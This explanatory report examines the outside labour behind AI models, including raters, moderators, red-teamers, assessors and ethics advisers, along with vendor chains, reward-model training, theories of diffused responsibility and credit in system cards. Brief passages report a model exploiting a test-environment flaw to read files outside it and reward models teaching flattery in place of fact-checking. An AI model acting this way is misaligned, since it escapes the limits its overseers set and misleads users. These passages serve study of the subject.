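# Ethics review and outside labour in AI development: who does the evaluation, moderation and safety work, and who is credited and accountable

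## Who does the outside work and how it enters a model

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, depend on many people they do not employ. Some write and grade the answers that a chatbot learns from. Others sort violent or sexual material so that engineers can train software to block it, attack a model to find its faults before the public does, test whether it could help someone build a weapon, or advise on whether a product should go on sale. The finished product carries the developer's name. Who deserves credit for the outside work, and who should answer for it when it fails, are open questions that are hard to discuss without knowing who these people are and what happens to their work after they hand it over.

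### The people

Data workers write, label, rate or check the material that developers use to train or test a model. A data worker who scores or compares a model's answers is a rater. Developers mostly buy this work from a labour vendor, a company that recruits and manages the workers and pays them out of the developer's fee. Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next*, an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, and found their work divided into many separate tasks. Some write "rubrics", checklists of what a good answer must contain, others grade the rubrics, and others grade a chatbot's answers against them. Some write the "golden output", the ideal answer, and then write out every step they took to reach it in the form of a chatbot's reasoning, so that a model can later follow the same steps. When a developer wants only tasks that its model cannot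 yet do, workers must first invent "stumpers", requests on which the model fails.

Content moderators review posts, chats or images against a set of rules and decide whether to allow them. Social media companies needed them long before chatbots existed, and often hire them through outsourcing firms, the industry that also runs call centres. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 such firms across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, with mostly North American and European clients. Two of its authors had reviewed Facebook posts through a firm called Sama, and one had reviewed TikTok content through another, Majorel. Moderators' decisions to keep or remove content then serve as training data for automatic detection. Some moderators also label data. Of the 81 people who answered the paper's questionnaire, 78 called themselves content moderators,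 and 18 of those also did labelling, though a union circulated the questionnaire and nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya.

Red-teamers attack a model to find harmful or faulty behaviour. A developer may hire subject specialists on short contracts, as OpenAI did with more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023. It may also buy attacks in bulk from a labour vendor, or offer a bounty to anyone who breaks a safeguard. In each case the developer pays, and it usually receives transcripts with the prompts that worked, the answers they produced and a judgement of how serious each failure is.

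Outside assessors are organisations that test models or review developers' safety practices and deliver a report. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, has relied on donations. It has accepted free access to models from the developers it evaluates, but no fees, while other assessors charge. What assessors may see and publish varies by agreement. Governments also run taxpayer-funded testing bodies, notably the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff have worked largely by voluntary agreement with developers, giving results to the company and to their own government and publishing some of them.

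Ethics advisers sit on boards, councils or panels that advise a company on whether and how to release a product. The company chooses them and pays them, if they are paid at all. They give opinions, which the company is normally free to ignore.

The developer therefore pays nearly everyone on this list, directly or indirectly. The main exceptions are government testers and the assessors that refuse fees, and even they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

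### From the developer to the individual

Katya, a pseudonym for one of the workers in Dzieza's article, answered an advertisement for copywriting jobs from a firm called Crossing Hurdles. The advertisement linked to Mercor, a vendor in San Francisco, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera. Mercor offered her a contract on condition that she pass a background check and install monitoring software. It put her on a project where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Other workers reviewed her work, and managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it within about a week.

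That chain has four links: the developer, Mercor, Crossing Hurdles and Katya. Other chains are longer because a vendor may recruit through a platform with a different name. Scale AI, one of the oldest large vendors, has used Outlier to find professionals and Remotasks for simpler labelling. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites an investigation in which Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it.

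Outsourcing offices can be just as confusing to the people who work in them. Some workers have contracts that describe them as customer service representatives, but they moderate content, label data and answer customers' queries in the same job. Pidoux and colleagues asked people which company they had worked for, as it appeared in their contract. Of the 68 who answered, 48 named Sama and 15 named Facebook or its parent Meta, which was Sama's customer. Four of those 15 named no outsourcing firm. The researchers take these answers as a sign of how contested the employment relationship is, not as proof that Meta employed anyone directly.

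The fastest-growing part of the market sells the judgement of professionals. Dzieza traces this growth to a worry among developers, from about the start of 2025, that training on general approval made chatbots sound clever but left them unreliable. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying people in those fields to write one. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the middlemen. Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as Mercor's customers.

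Handshake, which ran a recruitment site for American students, turned its network of some 30 million users into a supply of experts for AI training. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), in *A campus recruitment platform's extra $1 billion AI training business*, describes how an order proceeds. If a developer finds that its model cannot handle a task in oil and gas, for example, Handshake looks for people who have done that work and finds out what it involves. It then recreates the work setting, with the files and specialist software, and designs tasks and criteria for grading them.

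There are good practical reasons to hire through a vendor. A developer that needs three hundred tax accountants for three weeks cannot sensibly employ them itself, while a vendor that already knows thousands of accountants can assemble the group in days. Much of the money also goes to the workers. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Zhidongxi, 2026), which summarises a financial document obtained by The Information, reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Huxiu puts the share paid to workers at Handshake at 60 to 70 percent.

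The same document suggests why projects end suddenly. About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. A vendor with so few customers can promise its workers very little. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July.

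### How many people do this work

Nobody has a good count of the people who do this work, and the vendors' own numbers mix people who once registered with people who are working. In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that there were more than five million experts "in our network", while announcing that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Three months earlier, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. If both figures are right, well under one percent of the network is at work on a given day.

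The payroll figure is fairly plausible. Zhidongxi puts Mercor's annualized revenue in June 2026 at $2 billion, and two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day. The headcount is less certain. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*, a profile with figures from autumn 2025, reports that the company already claimed more than 30,000 experts when its annualized revenue was $500 million. Revenue then quadrupled, but the stated number of experts did not change. Perhaps each person now works more hours or on more expensive tasks, or perhaps the company has been repeating an old number.

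For the other vendors there are only scattered estimates:

- **Surge AI**: about 50,000 contractors and 130 employees, with revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to the investment researchers behind Sacra's *Surge AI*.
- **Scale AI**: more than 700,000 people with degrees, by its own account as Dzieza reports it, and a reported $870 million in revenue in 2024, according to Dzieza and Field (2025), in *Feeding the machine*.
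- **Handshake**: about $1 billion a year from AI work, of which it keeps some $300 million after paying its experts, according to Huxiu.

Adding the headcounts together would be a mistake, since one person can sign up with several vendors. According to a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, the annotation industry provides earnings for nearly 200,000 people and a further 9,000 full-time jobs. But Combs (2025) points out in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says* that Scale AI commissioned the report when the company had a stake in how US labour rules treat contractors.

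A far larger number also circulates, based on a misreading of a World Bank report. Du and Okolo write that the Bank estimates there are between 150 and 430 million "data laborers". *Working without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023) gives a range of 154 to 435 million for online gig workers of all kinds, including logo designers, software developers, translators, bookkeepers and management consultants. Microtasks such as image tagging are one of the report's eight categories, and even that one includes people who fill in surveys.

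The two ends of the range come from different methods. Datta and Chen got 154 million by scraping platforms' websites and analysing their traffic to estimate unique registered workers. A web survey in 17 countries gave them 132.5 million people whose main job is gig work, and adding those who do it on the side or occasionally brought the total to 435 million. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, noted that the report covers freelancing as well as microtasks. The range also leaves out some workers, such as a moderator on the staff of an outsourcing office in Nairobi, because Datta and Chen define gig work as work through a platform that does not employ the worker.

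The vendors that give figures each report tens of thousands of people active and hundreds of thousands or millions registered. There is no reliable world total.

### How a judgement changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. At that stage it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions well. Most data work comes afterwards. In the simplest kind, people write ideal answers, called golden outputs, and engineers train the model to reproduce them so that it learns their form and style.

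Comparisons take a longer route. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the method that OpenAI then used for ChatGPT. They worked with about 40 contractors, whom they found through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. A contractor saw between four and nine answers to one prompt and ranked them. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. They adjusted it until its numbers predicted the contractors' choices according to this formula:

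P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^-(rA - rB))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. P is one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. It depends only on the gap between the scores, which we can find by rearranging the formula: rA - rB = ln(P/(1 - P)).

Suppose 7 of 10 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The score gap that fits their votes is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If another pool of ten splits 4 to 6 on the same two answers, the gap is ln(4/6), or about -0.41, and a model trained on this pool's votes learns to prefer B. Combining the pools gives A 11 votes to 9 and a gap of about 0.20, a slight preference for A that matches neither pool.

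With only ten people in each group, a difference like this could easily be due to chance. Developers collect tens of thousands of comparisons, often with a single rater for each pair, and rely on the reward model to learn what the winning answers have in common. At that scale, chance differences tend to cancel out, but the effects of a taste that most raters share, or of an instruction that the vendor gave to all of them, do not.

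In the last step the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. In theory, full training multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^((rA - rB)/b), where b is the strength of the penalty. With b at 0.1, the first pool's gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800, and the second pool's votes multiply the odds of B by (3/2)^10, or about 58. Real training stops short of this but shifts the odds in the same direction, so a preference shared by seven in ten raters can become nearly a fixed habit in the product.

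A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature. Dzieza and Field call preference data a crude signal because a model may learn to tell users they have made an excellent point when the developer wanted it to check its facts.

Rubrics are an attempt to specify exactly what earns the score. A lawyer writing one for a legal memo might give five points for the right statute, three for noticing that a deadline has passed, and minus eight for an invented case. A memo that gets the statute and the deadline right scores 8, and the same memo with an invented case scores 0. Training on such scores pushes the model towards memos like the first. The lawyer thus decides what the model will treat as good legal work without working on the model directly.

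Developers use labels from moderators and data workers to train filters. Engineers show a program many examples marked harmful or harmless, and it learns to estimate the probability that new text or images are harmful. The developer then picks a threshold above which the system blocks the material or sends it to a person. A lower threshold catches more harmful material but also blocks more harmless material. The filter can clean training data, screen what users type, or check the chatbot's reply before anyone sees it. Pidoux and colleagues, citing a Time magazine investigation, report that workers at Sama in Kenya classified disturbing text for ChatGPT's systems. Filters can also learn from the labellers' mistakes. Du and Okolo cite a leaked Facebook document according to which the company's algorithms wrongly treated nonviolent Arabic content as terrorist content 77 percent of the time.

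Someone at the developer reads a red-teamer's transcript and decides whether and how to act on the finding. Engineers may retrain the model on the successful attacks, paired with the answers it should have given. They may also add the attacks to a filter's training examples, restrict a feature, or judge the risk tolerable and release the model as it is.

An assessor's report affects a model less directly, by informing decisions about its release. The large developers have published safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model has certain dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. An outside test can be evidence that a model has or lacks such an ability, and managers weigh it along with the company's own tests when they decide whether to release the model, delay it or limit who may use it. They also consider ethics advisers' opinions at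 this point, though these are usually not based on measurements or tied to a threshold.

An anonymous rater's click changes the reward model slightly without anyone deciding that it should, while a well-known assessor's warning may change a great deal or nothing, depending on what the developer decides.

### Where software does the grading

AI systems have taken over part of the raters' job. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model choose the less harmful of two answers, guided by a short list of written principles. The reward model was trained on both the human and the model comparisons. Automated classifiers also handle part of the content moderation that people once did. Du and Okolo welcome this because it spares workers some of the worst material, but they warn that such systems perform badly on slang, mixed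 languages and local context.

Grading with rubrics can also be automated. Once an expert has written down what makes a good answer, a model can apply the list to thousands of answers at little cost. Handshake is developing an automated grader called Gandalf to reduce its reliance on people. Mercor has bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in certain areas.

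For now, people still write many of the criteria, and vendors sell the work as verified human expertise. The vendors forbid workers to use AI for it, partly because models trained on other models' output tend to degrade. Workers do not always comply. A retail specialist told Dzieza that when Mercor cut the target time for a task from eight hours to three and a half, she switched off the monitoring software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for a prompt they would fail on, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

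It is uncertain whether demand for experts will last. Handshake may not be able to resell a skill once it has helped teach it to a model. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, argues that every new generation of models needs harder tasks to fail at, and the company's orders so far support his view. Mercor is hedging, and expects foundation-model companies to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from businesses that want to test and train their own AI agents.

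## Theories of how responsibility is lost when work is divided

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until morning. Raters may have preferred answers that sounded reassuring, following instructions that a labour vendor wrote. An engineer chose to train on their ratings, a red-teamer tested for something else, and a manager approved the release. None of them produced the answer alone. Several theories try to explain what happens to responsibility in cases like this. They disagree about when responsibility is lost and who gets blamed, so evidence can partly distinguish between them.

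### Many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands" in large organisations, where so many people contribute to an outcome that no individual seems answerable for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extended it to machine learning.

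Nissenbaum started from the common view that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Dividing the work separates cause from fault, because the last person to act before the harm is often not the one who made the important decision. She found this at several levels. Nobody in a company makes every decision about a product, separate groups write its parts, programs depend on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. With machine learning, a bias can enter through the choice of data and grow when engineers select a model. A firm that builds on someone else's trained model also inherits the decisions of everyone who worked on it.

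Ratings are an extreme case of divided work. The raters together shape the chatbot's behaviour, but removing any one of them would change it little. If anyone is at fault, it is more likely the person who wrote the instructions or decided how to use the ratings.

The theory predicts that harms are more likely to go unanswered when more organisations contribute and when they keep worse records. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that poor record-keeping creates a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. Cooper and colleagues think engineers can solve the tracing problem. If they are right, a log of who wrote and who approved each instruction should close much of the accountability gap. A case in which investigators had complete records but still could not tell who had decided would be evidence against their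 view.

Silence after a harm can also be deliberate. Nissenbaum allowed for both real puzzlement and avoidance, which look alike from outside, and confidentiality makes them harder to distinguish. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that red-teaming becomes harder to trace, and the workers harder to protect, when companies hand it out piecemeal to a scattered workforce. Red-teamers on a company's own staff may have signed agreements that stop them from raising concerns in public.

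Once the responsible person is identified, someone must also be able to hold them to account. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee, that can demand an explanation from the actor and may impose a penalty. By that definition, a data worker whose vendor checks every task is highly accountable, while the manager who approved the release may not be accountable to anyone outside the company.

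### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes blame quickly falls on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame so that the system still looks sound, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the stall warning stopped, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news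 reports concentrated on the pilots. Under the certification rules the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

Elish also discusses a case that went the other way. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the lawsuits went to its manufacturer. The comparison gives her theory some testable conditions. The nearest person should take the blame when:

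- the failure is sudden and public (the Therac-25 accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry);
- that person could see something was wrong and seemed able to stop it (the machine told its technicians that it had not delivered the dose);
- the system worked as its designers intended (the Therac-25 had a software fault).

Nissenbaum had used the same machine to illustrate the problem of many hands. The two readings are compatible because the manufacturer was easy to identify, but the individuals responsible within it were not. Anyone citing evidence about blame therefore has to specify whether it concerns companies or people.

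Elish's conditions fit a content moderator who leaves up a live video minutes before a killing. They fit a rater badly because the public never sees raters and their mistakes surface months later, mixed with thousands of other judgements. A vendor may still dismiss a rater for poor scores, but it does so privately. When a chatbot fails, the human nearest to the failure is often the user. The developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but still passed the main responsibility to their users.

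An essay on AIhub extends the idea from blame to credit. People near an automated system keep correcting its errors, and the AI gets the credit for being reliable. If so, we should find workers mentioned only when something goes wrong.

Elish's evidence is limited because she chose the accidents to illustrate her idea and studied mainly American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The operators also made real mistakes, so to show that blame is misplaced, a researcher needs a separate measure of how much control each party had.

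### Someone else's job

Responsibility can also be lost before any harm occurs. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Programmers divide large systems into modules, parts that others can use without knowing how they work. Widder and Nafus argue that this practice also shapes how engineers see their responsibilities, so that they come to regard whatever lies outside their module as outside their job.

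Their interviewees readily admitted that AI could do harm, but saw the remedy as someone else's responsibility. One man, who built translation demonstrations from existing components, did not take full responsibility for those components. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. Another, further from any user, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and learns that a customer's pipe has become a gun barrel. A technical lead with defence customers was much closer to the final use, but was glad that programme managers kept him out of conversations with those customers.

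Some teams passed their ethics paperwork to contractors. On one team, a contractor wrote the first "model card", a document that describes a model's uses and limits. A contractor elsewhere was frustrated at having to do the ethics tasks his temporary team had left undone. Outside workers can thus end up writing the documents used to show that a company took care, without having any authority over the product.

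If Widder and Nafus are right, people at every point in the chain will acknowledge a harm but say that someone next to them should deal with it. Teams will do tasks that fit within their own work, such as measuring a known bias, but neglect those that fall between teams. More ethics training should achieve little, because these engineers already knew about the harms. Giving a named person the time and authority to act should achieve more.

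The study also contains exceptions. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. A client asked another team to track the movements of garment workers. An engineer on that team watched the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She told the interviewers that her team let the project slide until the client withdrew. She may have been the only one who watched the footage, which suggests that seeing the affected people matters a good deal. The 27 interviews show how engineers explain their conduct, but they cannot show how often the work goes undone.

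In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder applied the argument to data workers. OpenAI had denied responsibility for the pay and conditions of people who labelled traumatic material for ChatGPT, on the grounds that it had outsourced the work. He compared this to Nike's early response to reports of sweatshops. Widder and Nafus suggest that AI companies should ask suppliers whether they pay labellers properly, the kind of question buyers of physical goods routinely ask.

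### The inspector's incentives

An outside assessor could catch problems that everyone else has left to others. But developers choose whether to take part and have a lot of say over the terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessors may avoid unwelcome findings to keep their access to future models. They also see a risk that assessors competing for contracts from the companies they inspect will resort to "rubber stamping", as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Several of these researchers work for assessors, so they know the pressure at first hand, though they also stand to gain from more auditing.

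A small model shows how the pressure works. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. An assessor has found something serious that the developer would rather not see in print. Future work from this developer is worth V, and candour has a probability p of losing it. If the assessor conceals the finding, there is a probability q that someone discovers this, at a cost of D. An assessor who cares only about money reports candidly only if

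q × D > p × V

If V is $1 million, p is 0.3, q is 0.05 and D is $2 million, the average cost is $300,000 for candour and $100,000 for concealment. Concealment is cheaper even though exposure would cost twice what the future work is worth. If only one of these numbers changes, candour becomes cheaper only when p falls below 0.10, q rises above 0.15, V falls below about $333,000, or D rises above $6 million.

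| Arrangement | Assumed change | Expected cost of candour | Expected cost of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | None | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Random assignment | p falls to 0.05 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Spot checks | q rises to 0.24 | $300,000 | $480,000 |
| Pooled fee with guaranteed income | V falls to $250,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |

Random assignment works because a developer that does not choose its next assessor cannot easily punish the last one. Some risk remains if developers can influence who is on the list. For spot checks, we assume that a regulator repeats one assessment in five and always discovers concealment when it does, which gives a 0.20 chance of discovery. The other four fifths keep the original 5 percent chance, which adds 0.04, for a total of 0.24.

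If developers pool their fees in a common fund but each still picks its own assessor, an assessor can still lose the next job by being candid. The fund helps if its manager chooses the assessors, or if it guarantees most of their income regardless of who invites them back. The table assumes that the fund guarantees three quarters of their income.

Refusing fees, as METR has done, does not reduce V to zero either, because access to the next model also has value. A fund cannot provide that access, but a legal right could secure it. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence on the alternatives. However, researchers have tried a combination of these changes with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

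The model leaves out professional norms, mission and reputation. If an assessor values honesty for its own sake at more than $200,000, it will choose candour in the original example even without reform. This is quite plausible, because many assessors are nonprofits whose staff care about safety. But a sense of mission can also favour silence, if staff believe their continued access prevents something worse. The effect of reputation is similarly ambiguous, because being known as strict attracts clients who want a credible report but puts off those who want an easy one.

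Assessments can be biased in a developer's favour without anyone lying. A developer can keep inviting lenient assessors, and an assessor can choose gentler wording or an easier test without noticing any bias. The best evidence would come from having assessors who depend on the developer and assessors who do not evaluate the same AI model, then comparing their findings. If both groups published findings equally unwelcome to the developer, the incentive to please the developer would matter less than the theory implies.

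### The case for dividing the work

Developers still have reasons to give some of this work to outsiders. A vendor that manages moderators all year can learn how to train them and when to move them off the worst material, which a developer hiring for three weeks cannot. Assessors also specialise, as Apollo Research does in deception by AI systems and SecureBio does in biological risks. Bringing all such work inside the developer would also end independent inspection.

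One view is that the problem of many hands comes largely from badly drafted contracts and rules, which could specify who must do what. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) describes distinct responsibilities for developers and deployers at each stage, from collecting and labelling data to testing. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a way to map such duties for safety-critical systems, and cites Thompson's advice to create oversight bodies and give conflicting duties to different people. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

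Aviation suggests that clear drafting is not enough. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish objects that this responsibility stayed with the pilot while much of the control moved to software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also notes that some risks arise only when parts from different suppliers interact, so no supplier can know about them when it signs a contract. Contracts work best for duties that a party can see and carry out, such as paying a wage or recording who approved an instruction.

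The argument that a buyer cannot run its suppliers' workplaces is a good one for daily supervision, but much weaker for prices, deadlines and the kind of material workers must look at, because the buyer has a large say in all of these. A developer in San Francisco does not set the shifts in a Nairobi office or know which moderator is struggling. If it tried to supervise the staff there, the vendor's managers would have less reason to look after them, and the developer might legally become their employer, a question that moderators have already taken to court.

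A developer that has to pay for harm has a strong claim to decide what it releases. Ethics advisers with a veto would lose little if they were wrong, and might block useful products out of caution. Cooper and colleagues come close to this position when they recommend strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm. In many cases that would be the developer, and victims would no longer need to work out which of the many people involved was at fault. But the argument holds only if the developer does pay. A developer that disclaims liability puts most of the risk of its decisions on other people, and Nissenbaum's 1996 essay described software companies that did this through licence terms while claiming strong ownership of their products.

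## What developers' documents show about who is named and credited

The company that owns a model decides who is credited for work on it. Those credits usually appear in the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some outside contributors appear there by name, some only as a firm or a headcount, and some not at all.

Authorship is the fullest form of credit. In research, an author has helped to shape the work and answers for what it claims. A named acknowledgement thanks a person but gives them no say over the text. Often a developer names only an organisation, so readers learn which institute ran a test but not who did the testing. Readers learn even less from an anonymous count, such as "seven academics", and if the developer mentions no one, they are left to assume that it did everything itself. Outsiders can check a person's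 claim to have tested GPT-4 if OpenAI has published that red-teamer's name, but not if it has published only a count.

These documents show what a company chose to publish, but they are weak evidence of how it treats people. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on catastrophic risk and cautioned that written commitments may not reflect practice. Similarly, a written promise of fair pay may not be kept, and a name may be missing because the person asked for anonymity.

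### Two early lists

OpenAI was once fairly open about its raters. In their 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues named the companies through which they had found about 40 contractors, described how they had screened and surveyed them, and thanked the contractors by name in the acknowledgements. Among the 19 who answered the survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at about 22 percent each, followed by Americans at 17 percent. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair, though people may hesitate to complain to the company that gives them work. The researchers did not state a wage.

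Alexej Savreux, one of the people thanked in OpenAI's paper, told NBC News in 2023 that he earned $15 an hour. Because the paper names him, readers can confirm that he worked for the company.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it thanked about 40 red-teamers by name and added that taking part did not mean they endorsed its deployment plans or policies. It had engaged more than 50 experts, so perhaps ten are missing from the list, and OpenAI did not explain why. It listed its own staff under the jobs they had done, such as vision or deployment, but gave no such list for the raters.

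The two documents may differ for reasons other than growing secrecy at OpenAI. A paragraph can list forty raters, but not the tens of thousands of people who now work for a large vendor. Researchers also customarily thank people in papers, while a system card is closer to a product's safety documentation. But the 2022 paper shows that a developer can name its raters and vendors, and report the raters' nationalities, without any obvious harm to its business.

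### What recent cards contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a short section on data workers, headed "Crowd workers". Anthropic says it finds them through "data work platforms" and that they choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model. It promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and follow its wellness standards wherever the workers are. It does not name any platform or country, or state any wage.

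The promise has some value because Anthropic has put the wellness standards into its contracts with the platforms and can presumably enforce them. It also gives critics more to hold Anthropic to than silence would. But outsiders cannot tell whether a platform is complying without knowing which platform it is or what Anthropic considers fair. The workers may not know either, because the contracts are between Anthropic and the platform. Consultants whom Anthropic hires directly are better off, since anyone can read Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) online.

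Anthropic has also changed how it describes its training data. Its 2025 card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, listed "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources. The corresponding paragraph for Fable 5.1 lists public information, "public and private datasets" and synthetic data from other models. The private datasets may well include contractors' work, but a reader could not tell from that paragraph that people had been paid to write any of it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, refers to information from "human trainers", who could be employees or a vendor's contractors.

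Developers credit outside assessors much more fully. Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 contains a summary that METR drafted under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). In July, Anthropic had named the UK AI Security Institute for its cyber tests of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the same institute and Apollo Research under separate headings on its contents page. Google also named both when it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, along with the security firms Vaultis and Dreadnode.

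The individuals who did these tests are mostly unnamed, partly by the assessors' own choice. METR's suggested citation for its summary lists only METR as author. In its account of the previous model, METR (2026) describes an interview with "a member" of an Anthropic research team, so the developer's employee is anonymous too. Staff at an assessor can still list their employer on a CV, so anonymity disadvantages them much less than it does a rater whose vendor will not reveal the client.

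Subject experts can fall between these groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether the model could predict the results of biology experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the description, which says that "seven academics" supplied 21 unpublished results. There may be a good reason to withhold their names, since naming them could show rivals what they are working on. Turner also quotes a passage in which OpenAI names Sequitur Research, which tested how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model could carry out.

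In the table below, a name counts only if it appears under the heading or in the passage where the developer describes the work.

| Contributors | Document | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 raters | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Individual names; both hiring channels named |
| More than 50 red-teamers | GPT-4 documents, 2023 | About forty individual names, with a disclaimer |
| Data workers | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Group description; no platform, wage or country |
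| METR | Mythos 5.2 card, described by METR | Organisation named; it drafted the text |
| UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Organisations named in headings |
| Sequitur Research | GPT-6.2 card, quoted by Turner | Organisation named |
| Seven academics | GPT-6.2 card, quoted by Turner | Anonymous count |

Developers may not name the outside party that made a discovery, even a significant one. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that "a partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, Anthropic named METR as the outside tester whose results agreed with Anthropic's own conclusion about automated AI research.

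An assessor that can publish its findings does not depend on the developer for credit. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. A rater who noticed a similar fault would have no comparable way to claim credit for finding it.

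### Labour in the transparency index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. The first edition, in 2023, had 100 yes-or-no indicators, seven of them about labour. Those seven covered whether people helped make the data, who employed them, where they lived, what they earned, what instructions they got, how the developer protected them and which other firms took part.

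Ten developers earned 12 of a possible 70 labour points. BLOOMZ, a model from the open research project BigScience, earned six out of seven. Meta and Anthropic earned two each, OpenAI and Stability AI one each, and Google and the other four none. BigScience probably found disclosure easier because it had no commercial secrets to protect, but its score shows that the questions were answerable.

In the latest edition, from December 2025, Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic a score of 1 for disclosing how it acquires data, citing the sentence about labelling services and paid contractors. That is reasonable for an indicator about methods, but it reveals little about labour, because Anthropic earned the point without identifying any service or contractor in that sentence. Transparency scores also don't measure how well workers are treated. A developer that published a terrible wage could outscore one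 that paid generously but didn't disclose it.

### What a name is worth

Most workers would first use credit as a job reference. Someone who has spent a year writing medical rubrics has a skill that another developer might pay for, but an employer can't check "confidential AI project" on a CV. With a verifiable record, the worker could ask for harder and better-paid tasks instead of starting again at the next vendor's entry test. How much more they would earn is unknown.

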